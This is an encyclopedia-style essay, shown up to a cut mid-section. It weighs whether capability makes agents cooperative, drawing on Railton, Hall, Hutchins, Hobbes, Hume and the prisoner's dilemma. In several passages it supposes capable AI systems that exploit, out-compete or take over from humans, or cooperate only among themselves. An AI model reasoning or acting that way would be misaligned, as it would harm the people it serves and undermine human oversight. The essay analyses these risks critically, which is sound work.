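# Whether capable agents tend to be cooperative

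## The claim and the terms it uses

Whether capable agents tend to be cooperative is a question in moral philosophy, game theory and AI research. An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or perhaps a computer program. A capable agent pursues its goals successfully across many kinds of tasks and over long periods. Humans are the most capable animals, and they also cooperate unusually widely with non-relatives. Some philosophers and AI researchers think these two traits are connected, and that a capable artificial agent would tend to cooperate too. Others regard cooperation as a bargain that agents keep only under certain conditions. Still others hold that an agent's capability does not determine its goals, a view best known as the orthogonality thesis.

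The answer matters for AI because many researchers fear a system that is far more capable than people and has dangerous goals. Such a system is less likely if more capable agents tend to be more cooperative. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines and rejects the extreme version of this idea, that a superintelligence (an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect) would necessarily have good goals and that nobody would therefore need to worry about harm from it.

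### The argument in premises

The argument for a link starts from two observations about people and ends in a forecast about machines:

1. Nearly all known human societies have moral codes, and those codes prescribe cooperation.
2. People without moral concern do badly in the long run.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that capable agents do better with cooperative norms than without them.
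4. So capable artificial agents will tend to adopt cooperative norms.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) defends a similar claim in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, though he relies more on how children learn than on surveys of societies.

The statement about moral codes has the strongest support. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and respecting other people's property. They found 962 such judgements, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. This result shows what people in these societies approve of, but not how often they cooperate or whether those who do get further in life.

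Evidence that people without moral concern do badly comes mostly from research on psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, deceit and lack of remorse, which psychologists often measure together with impulsive and antisocial conduct. A study that measures capability by asking colleagues for their opinion could find that immoral people are less capable even if no such link exists. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes a 2018 study by Stellar and Willer in which people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even while reporting that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. Researchers therefore need to measure capability separately from conduct, for example by test scores or by whether a person's long-term plans succeed.

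The argument depends mostly on the claim about the best explanation, which is weaker if other explanations are plausible. Moral codes may exist everywhere because people everywhere are roughly equal in strength and need one another. Psychopaths may do badly because they are impulsive, with their lack of concern for others having little to do with it. If so, both observations about people could be true without implying anything about capable agents in general.

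Some writers try to support the claim without evidence from humans. *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if cooperation has tangible benefits, a group of intelligent agents "will be forced to derive a protocol" for obtaining them, which is what the essay means by a moral code. The argument depends on cooperation having such benefits, and an agent that can get what it wants without the group may have no use for the protocol.

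In the podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Railton predicts that machines which learn and develop as agents among other agents will "find that they do better" if they can represent situations in quasi-moral terms. These representations are not centred on the agent itself, and they include who is reliable, competent and helpful. This seems plausible, but an agent could represent other people's interests without adopting norms that protect them. A swindler, for example, needs to know who is trusting and what they want at least as much as an honest dealer does.

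### How strong the claim is

"Tend to" is ambiguous, even if a defender of the argument says that cooperativeness is nearly necessary in a capable agent. The defender could mean that an uncooperative capable agent is impossible, that such an agent is possible but rarely arises, or that such agents do arise but lose out to cooperative rivals. Different observations would count against each of these claims.

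Hardly anyone claims that a capable agent cannot be uncooperative. One good counterexample would refute that claim, such as a person, company or machine that succeeds at many kinds of task for a long time and cheats or harms others whenever doing so benefits it. Dung reads Railton as claiming only that systems which develop superintelligence will acquire moral abilities by default. Railton grants that people high in Machiavellianism, a trait of calculated manipulation, can achieve considerable long-term success by taking advantage of others.

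If the claim is only that uncooperative capable agents are rare, one example is weak evidence against it, and what matters is how common such agents are. The claim would be doubtful if the usual ways of producing capable agents often produced uncooperative ones. It would also be doubtful if uncooperative agents were as common among the most capable agents as among the less capable, because capability would then make no difference to cooperation.

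Uncooperative agents might be rare in one population and common in another, so a claim that they are rare has to specify the population. It could be people who grew up in families, AI systems that companies train by current methods, or all the agents that anyone could in principle build. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits its forecast to superintelligence descended from large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast quantities of human text. The post describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, and treats defection as a pathological exception that remains logically possible. The post accepts that evidence of systems robustly preserving their goals as they become more capable would count against its forecast, since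 a system that keeps its original goals, whatever they are, is not being drawn towards cooperation.

*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative (2026)*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, makes nearly the opposite forecast. According to the paper, most AI research develops agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, even though the world is full of other parties who react to what the agent does. By this argument, a superintelligence produced by such research would be extremely good at solving tasks but probably not cooperative. The disagreement is therefore partly about what current training methods produce, and evidence about capable agents that arose in some other way would not resolve it.

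Suppose instead that uncooperative agents arise but lose out. Then it does not matter how many there are at the start. A long contest in which they matched or beat cooperative rivals would count against the claim. The claim applies only where there are rivals strong enough to matter, so it does not cover an agent without equals. It also depends on who is competing with whom. A community whose members share what they know may well outdo a community of cheats, as Railton expects, but a cheat inside the more successful community still does better than his honest neighbours. Losing also takes time, so a swindler who eventually goes bankrupt may have swindled people for ten years first.

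### Kinds of cooperativeness, and towards whom

A market trader might give her regular customers full weight but cheat strangers. Her regulars would call her honest, and from what they can observe, they would be right. But she could be honest with them for several reasons.

She may be honest because her customers would go elsewhere if they caught her cheating. This is *strategic cooperation*, which means cooperating because, and for as long as, it serves the agent's own goals. She may follow a rule against cheating regular customers, even when breaking it would benefit her, which is *norm-keeping*. Or she may have *concern for others*, meaning that she cares about her customers' interests for their own sake.

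On an ordinary market day, nobody could tell whether a trader is honest out of strategy, norm-keeping or concern for the customer. But when a regular customer makes one last purchase before emigrating, and will never be back to complain, a purely strategic trader gives short weight if she is sure that nobody else will hear of it, while a norm-keeper gives full weight as usual. Telling norm-keeping from concern requires a case that the rule against cheating doesn't cover, such as when the customer wants to buy, at a fair price, a sack of flour that he will have to leave behind at the border. A trader who merely keeps the rule sells it to him, whereas one who cares about him tells him he can't take it across, even though she loses the sale.

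The steps of the argument draw on different kinds of cooperativeness. Moral codes are evidence about norms, while psychopathy involves a lack of concern for others. The proposed explanation, however, is that capable agents do better by cooperating. On its face, this gives them a reason only for strategic cooperation, which ends when cooperating no longer benefits them. A defender also has to show that the most successful way to cooperate is to hold norms firmly or to care about others.

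Some optimists about AI expect less than that. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with those of humans would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. The reason given is that agents with conflicting goals, across species and among human groups, have frequently reached an equilibrium short of catastrophe. This sort of cooperation requires no shared values, but it is less reliable because a change in circumstances could end it.

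*Scope* is the set of agents towards whom an agent is cooperative, and it can vary whatever the agent's motive. The trader may be devoted to her regulars and cheat everyone else. Human moral codes are often limited in scope. In the codebook that Curry and colleagues used to classify their passages, respect for property means not stealing "from your group at least", and examples of cooperative behaviour include favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it. They also mention thieves who loyally cooperate to rob a bank. Near-unanimous agreement that cooperation is good is therefore compatible with a great deal of harm to outsiders.

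The scope of cooperation also doesn't automatically widen as agents get better at working together. *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, a sequel to the LessWrong essay, describes the splintering of a society into tribes as one way cooperation can fail, because agents who deal mainly with their own subgroup have little incentive to cooperate with anyone outside it. For artificial agents, the pressing question is whether the scope includes humans. Many AI systems might cooperate smoothly with one another but treat people as the trader treats strangers.

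### The prisoner's dilemma

A simple game called the prisoner's dilemma makes it easy to see why the trader cheats strangers. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that exchanges of goods can have the same structure, so the trader illustrates the game as well as the prisoners do.

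A stranger who is passing through town buys flour from her. She can give full weight or short weight, and he can pay in good coin or in forged coin. Neither can check until they have parted. In the terms of the game, an honest move is *cooperating* and a dishonest one is *defecting*. The usual numbers, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, are 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In each cell the trader's points come first:

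| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Trader defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the stranger's coin is good, the trader gets 3 points for giving full weight and 5 for short weight. If the coin is forged, she gets 0 for full weight and 1 for short weight. She does better by cheating in both cases, so defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning it is the better move whatever the other player does. The stranger can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

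The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. Each player needs to know only his or her own payoffs, so the result does not depend on suspicion or misunderstanding. It does not depend on selfishness either, since the points can stand for anything a player wants. Two charities with different causes could be in the same position. Greater intelligence would not help by itself, because a more capable trader with the same goals would only see sooner that giving short weight is profitable.

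Concern for others changes the result because it changes what the players want. Suppose the trader counts each of the stranger's points as worth *w* of her own. Against a cooperator, full weight is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and short weight is worth 5, so she prefers full weight if *w* is greater than 2/3. Against a defector, full weight is worth 5*w* and short weight is worth 1 + *w*, so she prefers full weight if *w* is greater than 1/4. If *w* is above 2/3, she therefore cooperates whatever the stranger does. A norm-keeper may cooperate even if *w* is zero, because she follows her rule even when breaking it would earn her more points. A purely strategic trader has neither the rule nor the concern, so she defects.

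All of this holds for a game played once. Repetition can change it, and the trader's regular customers come back every week.

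## The case that capability brings cooperativeness

Peter Railton's case for a link between capability and cooperation starts from how small children learn, since they deal with the same few people many times a day and depend on them for nearly everything. Railton contrasts two ways an artificial system might come to be ethical. Engineers could build a general intelligence first and then add a moral component, such as a set of rules, but anyone able to add that component could presumably remove it and leave the system as clever as before. Alternatively, a system might become both intelligent and responsive to ethical matters through the same learning, so that nobody could remove its ethics without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton's paper explores this second possibility.

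He wants to explain what he calls sensitivity to ethical concerns, a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. His argument is much stronger on detecting those features than on responding to them.

### Learning begins with trust

Railton takes general intelligence to be the ability to solve open-ended problems, and he thinks humans owe most of theirs to one another. He reports that a two-year-old child working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds will join someone in a task that needs shared attention and separate roles, and then share the proceeds without prompting, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Language, teaching and trade all build on this kind of cooperation, and Railton thinks these explain why humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees may disappear from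 the wild.

Learning also requires trust, beginning with trust in one's own eyes and memory. An infant has no proof that her senses are reliable, and she can't get any without using them. She has to rely on them first, form expectations, and correct herself when the expectations fail. Railton compares this to opening a repeated game with a cooperative move. The trust is *defeasible*, meaning she can withdraw it if experience gives her reason to.

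Much the same goes for relying on other people. An infant who refused to rely on anyone without evidence of their reliability would miss the experiences that could provide that evidence. So infants trust by default and become choosier as they learn. Railton thinks adults are in a similar position, because what they can learn and achieve depends on an even wider circle of people. He cites Hobbes for the idea that strangers can cooperate if they are willing to cooperate first, without a guarantee that others will do the same, and to return cooperation when they receive it. He also cites later work in game theory which found that these dispositions can spread through a population and hold out against opportunists.

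Being ready to rely on others does not make someone reliable, since a child could trust everyone around her and give nothing back. Railton answers that infants reciprocate care as far as they can, and that their responsiveness helps to hold adults' attention. This is plausible for infants, who have few other ways to get what they need.

Railton next draws on the "good regulator theorem" from control theory, which he takes to hold that an ideally effective controller of a system must use a model of that system. People are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so she needs a model of them. At first she may use her own mind as a template. That works badly when others want or believe something different, so she gradually learns to represent their states of mind separately from her own. She also learns how people treat third parties, and this affects whom she imitates, whether or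 not she is attached to them.

By then the child has most of what she needs to detect ethically relevant features. Suppose an adult knocks another child over. Knowing whether he meant to do it helps her predict what he will do next and judge whether he is merely clumsy or bears ill will. She needs to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm for these purposes anyway, so she doesn't need a separate moral faculty to do it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton likewise says that children's moral development keeps pace with their grasp of causes and of other minds.

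Railton also cites brain-imaging studies, which have found that ethical judgement relies heavily on the default network, a set of brain regions that people also use to remember, imagine possible futures and work out what others think. This is what one would expect if people used general abilities to make ethical judgements, although Railton thinks it is much too early for a definitive picture.

The other support comes from Railton's polls of his students at the University of Michigan on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone does something that kills one other person. About 80% approve of pulling a lever to send the trolley down a sidetrack where one worker stands. About 75% say you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists explain the difference by saying that people recoil from using muscular force on someone close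 by. So Railton also asks about a case without force, in which you beckon to a distant man and he steps into the trolley's path. Between 60% and 70% of students still say you shouldn't. Yet 70% to 90% approve of waving the five workers off the track when the same gesture draws another man onto it.

The students divided the cases the same way when asked about trust. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but for most, pulling the lever or waving would make no difference. Railton hypothesizes that the students ask themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, which requires a general model of how people behave. He treats the polls as only suggestive, since they were hardly controlled experiments. They also concern how people judge others rather than how people behave.

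### What young children do

The developmental studies are the most direct evidence in Railton's paper because some of them concern behaviour. The table groups the main findings by whether they mostly show that children understand other people or that children are motivated by other people's interests.

| Age | What children do | Mostly shows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Infer people's goals from their behaviour | Understanding |
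| About 1 year | Use the situation to tell deliberate actions from accidents | Understanding |
| Second year | Try to help an adult, even a stranger, finish a task at which the adult has failed | Motive |
| Toddlers | Share the gains of a joint task with a new partner | Motive |
| 3 to 4 years | Resist an authority's rule that they think harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason | Both |
| 3 to 4 years | Share their own gains to make up for an unfair division, and try to stop wrongs done to others | Both |

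Children help and share without encouragement or any promise of reward, which is hard to explain as a simple bargain. Their resistance to rules suggests that they do more than absorb what adults tell them. Railton adds that researchers have observed this resistance in a range of cultures, and that in many societies adults give children relatively little direct instruction.

Children who are better at modelling other minds tend to have better relations with their peers, both at the time and later, even after researchers control for other abilities. The peer skills include recognising others' needs and playing without conflict, but also joining new groups and standing up for oneself, which a charming, manipulative child might do very well.

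Railton acknowledges what he calls a dark side. As infants come to understand social relations better, they start to favour what is familiar, and later the people they see as members of their own group. He doubts that this preference is hard-wired, and notes that learning together towards shared goals can counteract bias. Still, better social understanding here comes with narrower cooperation, at least for a time.

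### Psychopaths, trust games and Machiavellians

If ethics and intelligence are entangled, people who lack ethical responsiveness should also have deficits outside ethics. Railton presents psychopathy as suggestive evidence that they do. He cites research that found psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others, contrary to the popular image of them as supremely rational. He thinks these deficits help explain why psychopaths struggle to keep to long-term plans and maintain relationships.

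Even if studies of psychopathy show that poor attention and foresight interfere with moral learning, this would only mean that becoming ethical requires some general ability. Railton's claim that removing the ethics would damage the intelligence depends on the converse, that general ability requires ethical responsiveness. The relevant test would be a person with good attention and foresight but no concern for others.

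Railton grants that successful Machiavellians exist and may be quite intelligent by conventional measures. But he argues that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. Self-driving cars that pool what each has learned about the road, for example, will learn to drive safely in far more situations than cars that each keep their data for competitive advantage. Railton thinks AI research is ultimately after the kind of intelligence that can sustain such sharing.

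Railton supports this with experiments on trust games. In a typical version, one player can give money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. If both players care only about their own money and play once, the recipient would keep everything, so the first player sends nothing. Economists call this the rational strategy. People who score high on Machiavellianism are more likely to play something like it, but Railton says that no known human community mostly plays this way, and that the communities that work together most effectively to expand their capacities depart from it the most.

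Railton compares communities, and working together effectively is already a form of cooperation. So it is not very surprising that people in communities that work together effectively trust one another. It would be stronger evidence if communities that were more capable in some independent sense, such as technical skill or individual problem-solving, were also more trusting.

Railton's reply to the Machiavellian also leaves open the possibility that a machine could be an exploiter. Humans have already built the community and written down much of what it knows, so an artificial system that learns from those writings gets a large share of the benefit without having had to sustain the community.

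### From representing interests to caring about them

The main gap in the argument is that an agent can know what others want without being moved by it. Railton addresses this most directly when he explains how an artificial system could have a kind of empathy without feelings. The system would have to model others' internal states from their behaviour and give "intrinsic weight" to their goals when comparing possible actions.

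The trader from the prisoner's dilemma makes it easy to see how much depends on that weight. She counted each of the stranger's points as worth *w* of her own. More generally, an agent that follows Railton's recipe could score an action *a* like this:

*V(a) = U(a) + w × Û(a)*

Here *U(a)* is how well the action serves the agent's own goals, *Û(a)* is the agent's estimate of how well it serves the other party's goals, and *w* is the weight. Learning about other people makes *Û* more accurate, which is useful even if *w* is zero, as it is for the swindler. The pressure to predict accurately therefore gives an agent a reason to improve *Û* but doesn't, by itself, give it a reason to raise *w*.

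Something clearly makes humans cooperative. Toddlers help strangers without reward, and Railton cites research suggesting that people more or less by default give weight to others' interests, beyond what serves their own. He adds that this disposition can be self-reinforcing. But his comparison with chimpanzees makes it doubtful that the disposition comes from learning ability. If human and chimpanzee two-year-olds solve problems alone about equally well, and only the humans share spontaneously, then individual capability doesn't explain the difference. In Railton's account, the cooperative disposition came first and human capability grew out of it. That explains well how humans became so capable, but it gives much less reason to expect cooperativeness in an agent that became capable by some other route.

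Capable agents may also cooperate for mutual benefit. Railton thinks that agents able to foresee consequences, make commitments and regulate their own behaviour could bargain with us over terms that everyone would then keep. This wouldn't require emotions like ours. Governments, firms, universities and unions have no unified consciousness, yet they make contracts, keep to them and police compliance. The example supports the claim about norm-keeping fairly well, but it doesn't show concern for others, since a firm may keep its contracts only because a court would otherwise fine it. Railton also mentions that people have had to develop countervailing institutions to work with such bodies, and he calls this a work in progress.

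At the end of the paper, Railton applies the same thought to superintelligence. He expects humans to be more valuable to it as partners than as "peons or fodder", since a society that shares knowledge will probably learn more and adapt better than one built on domination. He writes that superintelligent machines should be able to see this, but admits that we can only speculate. If he is right, such machines have a strategic reason to cooperate with people as long as people have something to teach them.

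Finally, designers could supply the weight. Railton suggests giving artificial systems a few starting dispositions, such as curiosity and default trust or cooperativeness, and letting them "grow up socially" alongside people. Designers would put the motive in near the beginning, and learning would then develop it. This may well be a good way to build AI, but it weakens the claim about capability. Systems would become cooperative as they became capable if someone had started them off in the right way, and builders with no interest in doing so could start them off differently. Dung disputes even the more modest claim that superintelligent systems would acquire moral abilities by default.

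It is also unclear whether a cooperative disposition, once in place, would be hard to remove. Default trust is most valuable at the outset, when the learner knows nothing about whom to trust, and Railton describes trust as becoming more selective with experience. An agent might need to be cooperative to learn about people, but be able to do without most of that cooperativeness once it has learned. Railton's paper doesn't rule this out, and it is the case that matters most for a system that already knows a great deal.

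### Hall on why smarter machines would be better

J. Storrs Hall reaches a similar conclusion with arguments drawn mostly from economics. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he responds to the fear that a psychopathic AI with superhuman abilities will suddenly appear and take over. He claims that people have become morally better over the past forty thousand years mostly because they have become smarter. Human genes have hardly changed in that time, but people once lived in tribes of a few hundred that were almost constantly at war, and many now live largely at peace in societies the size of a continent. Hall attributes this change to better ideas, and he expects AI systems to consist entirely of ideas, without our animal inheritance.

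He thinks that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. In support, he notes that criminality correlates with lower IQ, and that countries with stable institutions are far richer than countries where the rule of law has broken down. According to World Bank figures from 2006, wealth per head was $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Most of the wealth in rich countries is intangible, and institutions account for roughly half of the intangible part.

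Neither fact supports his argument very strongly. People with high IQs usually have better lawful ways to make money, and the cleverest criminals are the least likely to show up in the statistics. The wealth figures suggest that people benefit from living in an honest society, but they don't show whether each person benefits from being honest.

Hall's best-known argument for cooperation between unequals is the law of comparative advantage, by which two people can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, Joe spends his making eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe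 ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

The example compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking Joe's workshop. Hall expects AI systems to reproduce by copying themselves. If you could put a copy of yourself at Joe's bench, it would make 32 doohickeys a day, whereas trade got you eight in exchange for 12 widgets. Comparative advantage is a reason to trade with Joe if you have to leave him his bench, but it doesn't explain why you would leave it to him.

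Some of Hall's other reasons apply better to artificial agents. An AI system has no fixed lifespan, so it has more future to lose, and it can't count on dying before anyone discovers what it did. AI systems could track the behaviour of many more partners than humans can. They might also be able to guarantee their behaviour with something like open-source code, which others could inspect to see how they will act. In a community of such agents, honest members could find one another and keep cheats out. Hall compares this to the success of *tit for tat* in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That strategy opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move.

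He also asks which good traits would survive if an AI system rewrote itself many times. He calls these *invariants*, a mathematical term for properties that stay the same while the thing itself changes. His candidates include intelligence, knowledge of economics and game theory, the ability to guarantee one's trustworthiness, and enlightened self-interest. A system would have little reason to delete these traits, because they are useful for almost any goal. But a list chosen for that reason leaves out concern for others. A system with all these traits would cooperate when that served its goals, and the ability to guarantee its trustworthiness would be useful only where others demanded the guarantee.

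Hall concedes that differences in ability among AI systems could be much greater than among humans, which could remove the pressure to return favours. He also thinks that any set of goals implies some self-interest, since two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource that both could use. He expects corporate systems to be aggressive and selfish, and he describes an AI without a conscience as a superhuman psychopath that someone will almost certainly build. He therefore accepts that capable agents can be uncooperative, but hopes that cooperative ones will outnumber or outcompete them. That depends on there being many systems of comparable strength, which he expected because he thought progress would be gradual. He thought so partly because he expected the first human-level systems to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming has been one of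 the skills at which AI systems have improved fastest.

Hall and Railton disagree about children. Hall writes that babies are "born to lie, cheat, and steal", and he quotes a remark that two-year-olds completely lack empathy. He thinks evolution prepares children for the nastiest surroundings and civilisation socialises them out of behaving that way. The experiments on helping and sharing are evidence against this view. But if Hall were right, Railton would lose much of his evidence that a learner starts out cooperative. Hall's own argument would be largely unaffected, because he proposes to build machines that start out nice.

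### Moral codes as agreements among selfish agents

Hall and Railton both hope that machines will take part in something like a human community. In *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, DeLesley Hutchins asks whether the morality of such communities is a quirk of primate evolution or something other intelligent agents could derive for themselves. His three-part series is named after a theory by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, the lead author of the 60-society survey. In *Morality as Cooperation*, Curry uses the mathematics of games in which both sides can gain to identify the recurring problems of cooperation, and predicts that what people call morality is a collection of solutions to them.

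Hutchins argues that the theory can be tested. If it is right, behaviour that a society calls good or bad should be traceable to some past advantage or harm to the group, and matters that don't affect the group's success, such as preferring chocolate to vanilla, should carry no moral weight. He suggests that useful moral codes spread because groups with better codes outcompete others or because other groups copy them. His example of copying is Japan's adoption of Western ideas in the Meiji Restoration.

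In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, Hutchins tries to derive a moral code from selfish agents with different goals. In his sense, a moral code restricts which actions an agent may take but leaves it free to pursue its own goals within those limits. Agents arrive at one in three stages. An agent first notices that some action was good or bad for itself. For example, it might be pleased that someone killed a competitor. It then generalises to a simple rule about actions of that type. Finally, it asks what would happen if everyone were allowed to act that way, and sees that general permission to kill would destroy the cooperation it relies on. Agents resolve any remaining disagreements by negotiating.

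He imagines three agents that want paperclips, profit and biodiversity respectively. He expects them to agree on a code that gives each as much freedom to pursue its goal as is compatible with the others having the same freedom. The profit-seeker might sell steel to the paperclip-maker while the biodiversity agent "looks on helplessly from the sidelines". The code protects the parties to the agreement, and the animals the biodiversity agent cares about aren't parties to it.

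The agents in this scheme follow a code only if they benefit from it on balance, so Hutchins also requires enforcement. Without enforcement, *free riders* could take the benefits of others' cooperation and contribute nothing. This cooperation is strategic, but it could still be very valuable, and it has the advantage over Railton's account that it doesn't require an explanation of how an agent comes to care.

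Hutchins proposes testing the idea by simulation but reports no results. Software agents would live in a world with opportunities for trade and combat, and each would learn by trial and error to pursue its own objective. The experimenter would assign different codes to different groups at the start, and the codes of the more successful groups would evolve further. Because the agents start with codes, the simulation could show which codes work best for groups bound by them, but not that capable agents tend to adopt a code in the first place.

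Hutchins lists seven ways in which the whole approach could fail:

- There may be only one dominant agent, which has no group to cooperate with.
- The group may splinter into tribes that compete with one another.
- Some agents may be powerful enough to dominate others instead of cooperating.
- The state that enforces the code may be too strong for its citizens to control, or too weak to keep order.
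- Agents may be self-sufficient and so have no need of others.
- Agents without empathy may cooperate only while it pays, as psychopaths do.
- The agents may draw the *moral sphere*, the set of beings whose interests count, so that it leaves humans out.

He thinks simulations could help with all of these except the moral sphere. He would like agents to draw it as widely as is practical, but he admits that he can't derive this from first principles. Agents arrive at a code by reasoning about what is good for the group, and that reasoning doesn't determine who belongs to the group. So by his own account, the series doesn't establish that capable agents will be cooperative towards humans.

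### Intelligence as something social from the start

Some recent writers would deny that an agent first exists alone and then chooses whether to cooperate. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats prediction as fundamental to intelligence and to life, and says intelligence has both social and evolutionary origins. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he builds on the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory of *symbiogenesis*, which holds that the merging of different organisms into more complex ones played a key part in the evolution of cells. He thinks AI models also become more complex and intelligent by entering into symbiotic relationships.

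He can cite some experimental work. The abstract for his Berkman Klein Center talk *What Is Intelligence?* describes his group's research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The abstract reports more cooperation than the selfish dynamics of classical game theory would produce. It also links cooperation to "intelligence explosions" in highly social animals, in which researchers have studied how troop size relates to brain size.

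Even if every complex intelligence did arise from smaller parts that came to cooperate, that would only tell us about relations among the parts. A lion's trillions of cells cooperate very well, but the lion still kills antelopes. To argue from symbiogenesis that AI systems and humans will cooperate, one has to show that the two are becoming parts of the same whole and that neither could do well by leaving it.

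Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded Softmax, a San Francisco start-up that works on what they call *organic alignment*. In Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back with Softmax*, Shear claims that general principles govern alignment in any group of intelligent learners, whether an ant colony, a human team or the cells of a body. Softmax's *Scaling Alignment* outlines the company's method, which is to run simulations of simple game-like worlds in which each agent tries to learn its role from the others. Softmax holds that this requires a very general learning process, one as powerful as evolution or culture. If so, agents need to be capable in order to cooperate well, which is different from the claim that capability depends on cooperation.

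*Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on "Organic Alignment"* reproduces an exchange in which Shear argues that getting smarter helps an agent stay aligned if it is already in a "shared attractor basin". The attractor is a state of mutual cooperation, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Shear's remark gives no reason to expect that agents outside the basin would be drawn in as they get smarter. He also accepts that agents never finish aligning themselves and that every step can lead to a mistake. He compares failed organic alignment to cancer, in which cells keep growing at the expense of the body.

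His questioner asked whether the basin would stay stable if attacking were much easier than defending. A single defector could then do more damage than the cooperators could prevent, however well they got on. Shear replied that organic alignment on a large scale requires more than cells that generally try to stay aligned. Bodies also have an immune system, which destroys many of the cells that go wrong. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects more bluntly that humans also align with one another organically, and that this process has produced people like Stalin and Mao.

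## The case that cooperation is a bargain that depends on power

An older tradition in philosophy treats all cooperation as strategic, a bargain between parties who have their own goals and need not come to care about one another. On this view, greater capability can make an agent more or less cooperative. A more capable agent is better at seeing the long-run gains from cooperating, but it may also be better at cheating unnoticed, managing without its partners and overpowering them.

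### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a character called the Foole, who claims that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever you benefit from doing so. The Foole thinks this is especially true when the benefit is so large that you no longer need to worry about other people's power, such as when a rebel seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes considers only cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can compel performance. If neither side has performed and nobody can enforce the agreement, he thinks it binds neither of them, because each has reason to fear that the other won't perform. The market trader faces the first kind of case if her customer has handed over good coin and she is about to weigh out his flour.

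Hobbes then argues that the Foole has miscalculated. Where no common power keeps order, nobody can hope to survive by strength or wit alone, so everyone needs allies. A person who breaks agreements, and so shows that he thinks it reasonable to break them, can join or stay in a group of allies only if its members misjudge him. He can't reasonably count on their mistakes, and good luck doesn't make his choice wise if it was likely to ruin him. A rebel who wants the kingdom can't reasonably expect to win it either, and if he does, he teaches others to take it from him the same way.

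This reply relies on the fact that the Foole, like other people, needs allies, can't reliably deceive them, and can't expect to defeat them. Behind this is the claim that people are roughly equal, which Hobbes's *Leviathan* defends earlier by arguing that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. The reply therefore gets weaker as the Foole gets more capable. It gives no reason to keep faith to an agent that needs nobody, or that has good evidence its rebellion would succeed.

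Even if people are unequal, Hobbes says, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to treat them as equals. This is a good point about proud people who are able to fight, but it has much less force if the stronger side loses nothing when they refuse peace.

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a "sensible knave" who is more careful than the Foole. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and cheats only in the exceptional cases where he can add to his fortune without doing much damage to society. Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer such a person would accept.

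Hume offers several answers anyway. He says decent people feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, but the knave evidently doesn't feel it. Hume also thinks that even a knave who is never caught has made a bad trade, since he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". That may well be true of human happiness, but it gives no reason for honesty to an agent that wouldn't enjoy having a good character.

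Hume's remaining answer appeals to the knave's own interests. Knaves plan to cheat in moderation, he says, but sooner or later they give in to a big temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. This argument assumes that knaves have weak self-control. A knave who can tell safe opportunities from dangerous ones and resist the dangerous ones runs little risk of this. If capability includes self-control and good judgement of risk, as it seems to, capable knaves should do better than incapable ones.

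### When rules of justice have a point

In an earlier part of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks what rules of justice are for, by which he means mainly rules about property and promises. He thinks they exist only because they are useful, and he tests this by imagining circumstances in which they would be useless. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar argument two centuries later in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart assumes only that people want to survive, and lists five obvious facts about them that make rules against violence, theft and broken promises necessary. The lists overlap a good deal:

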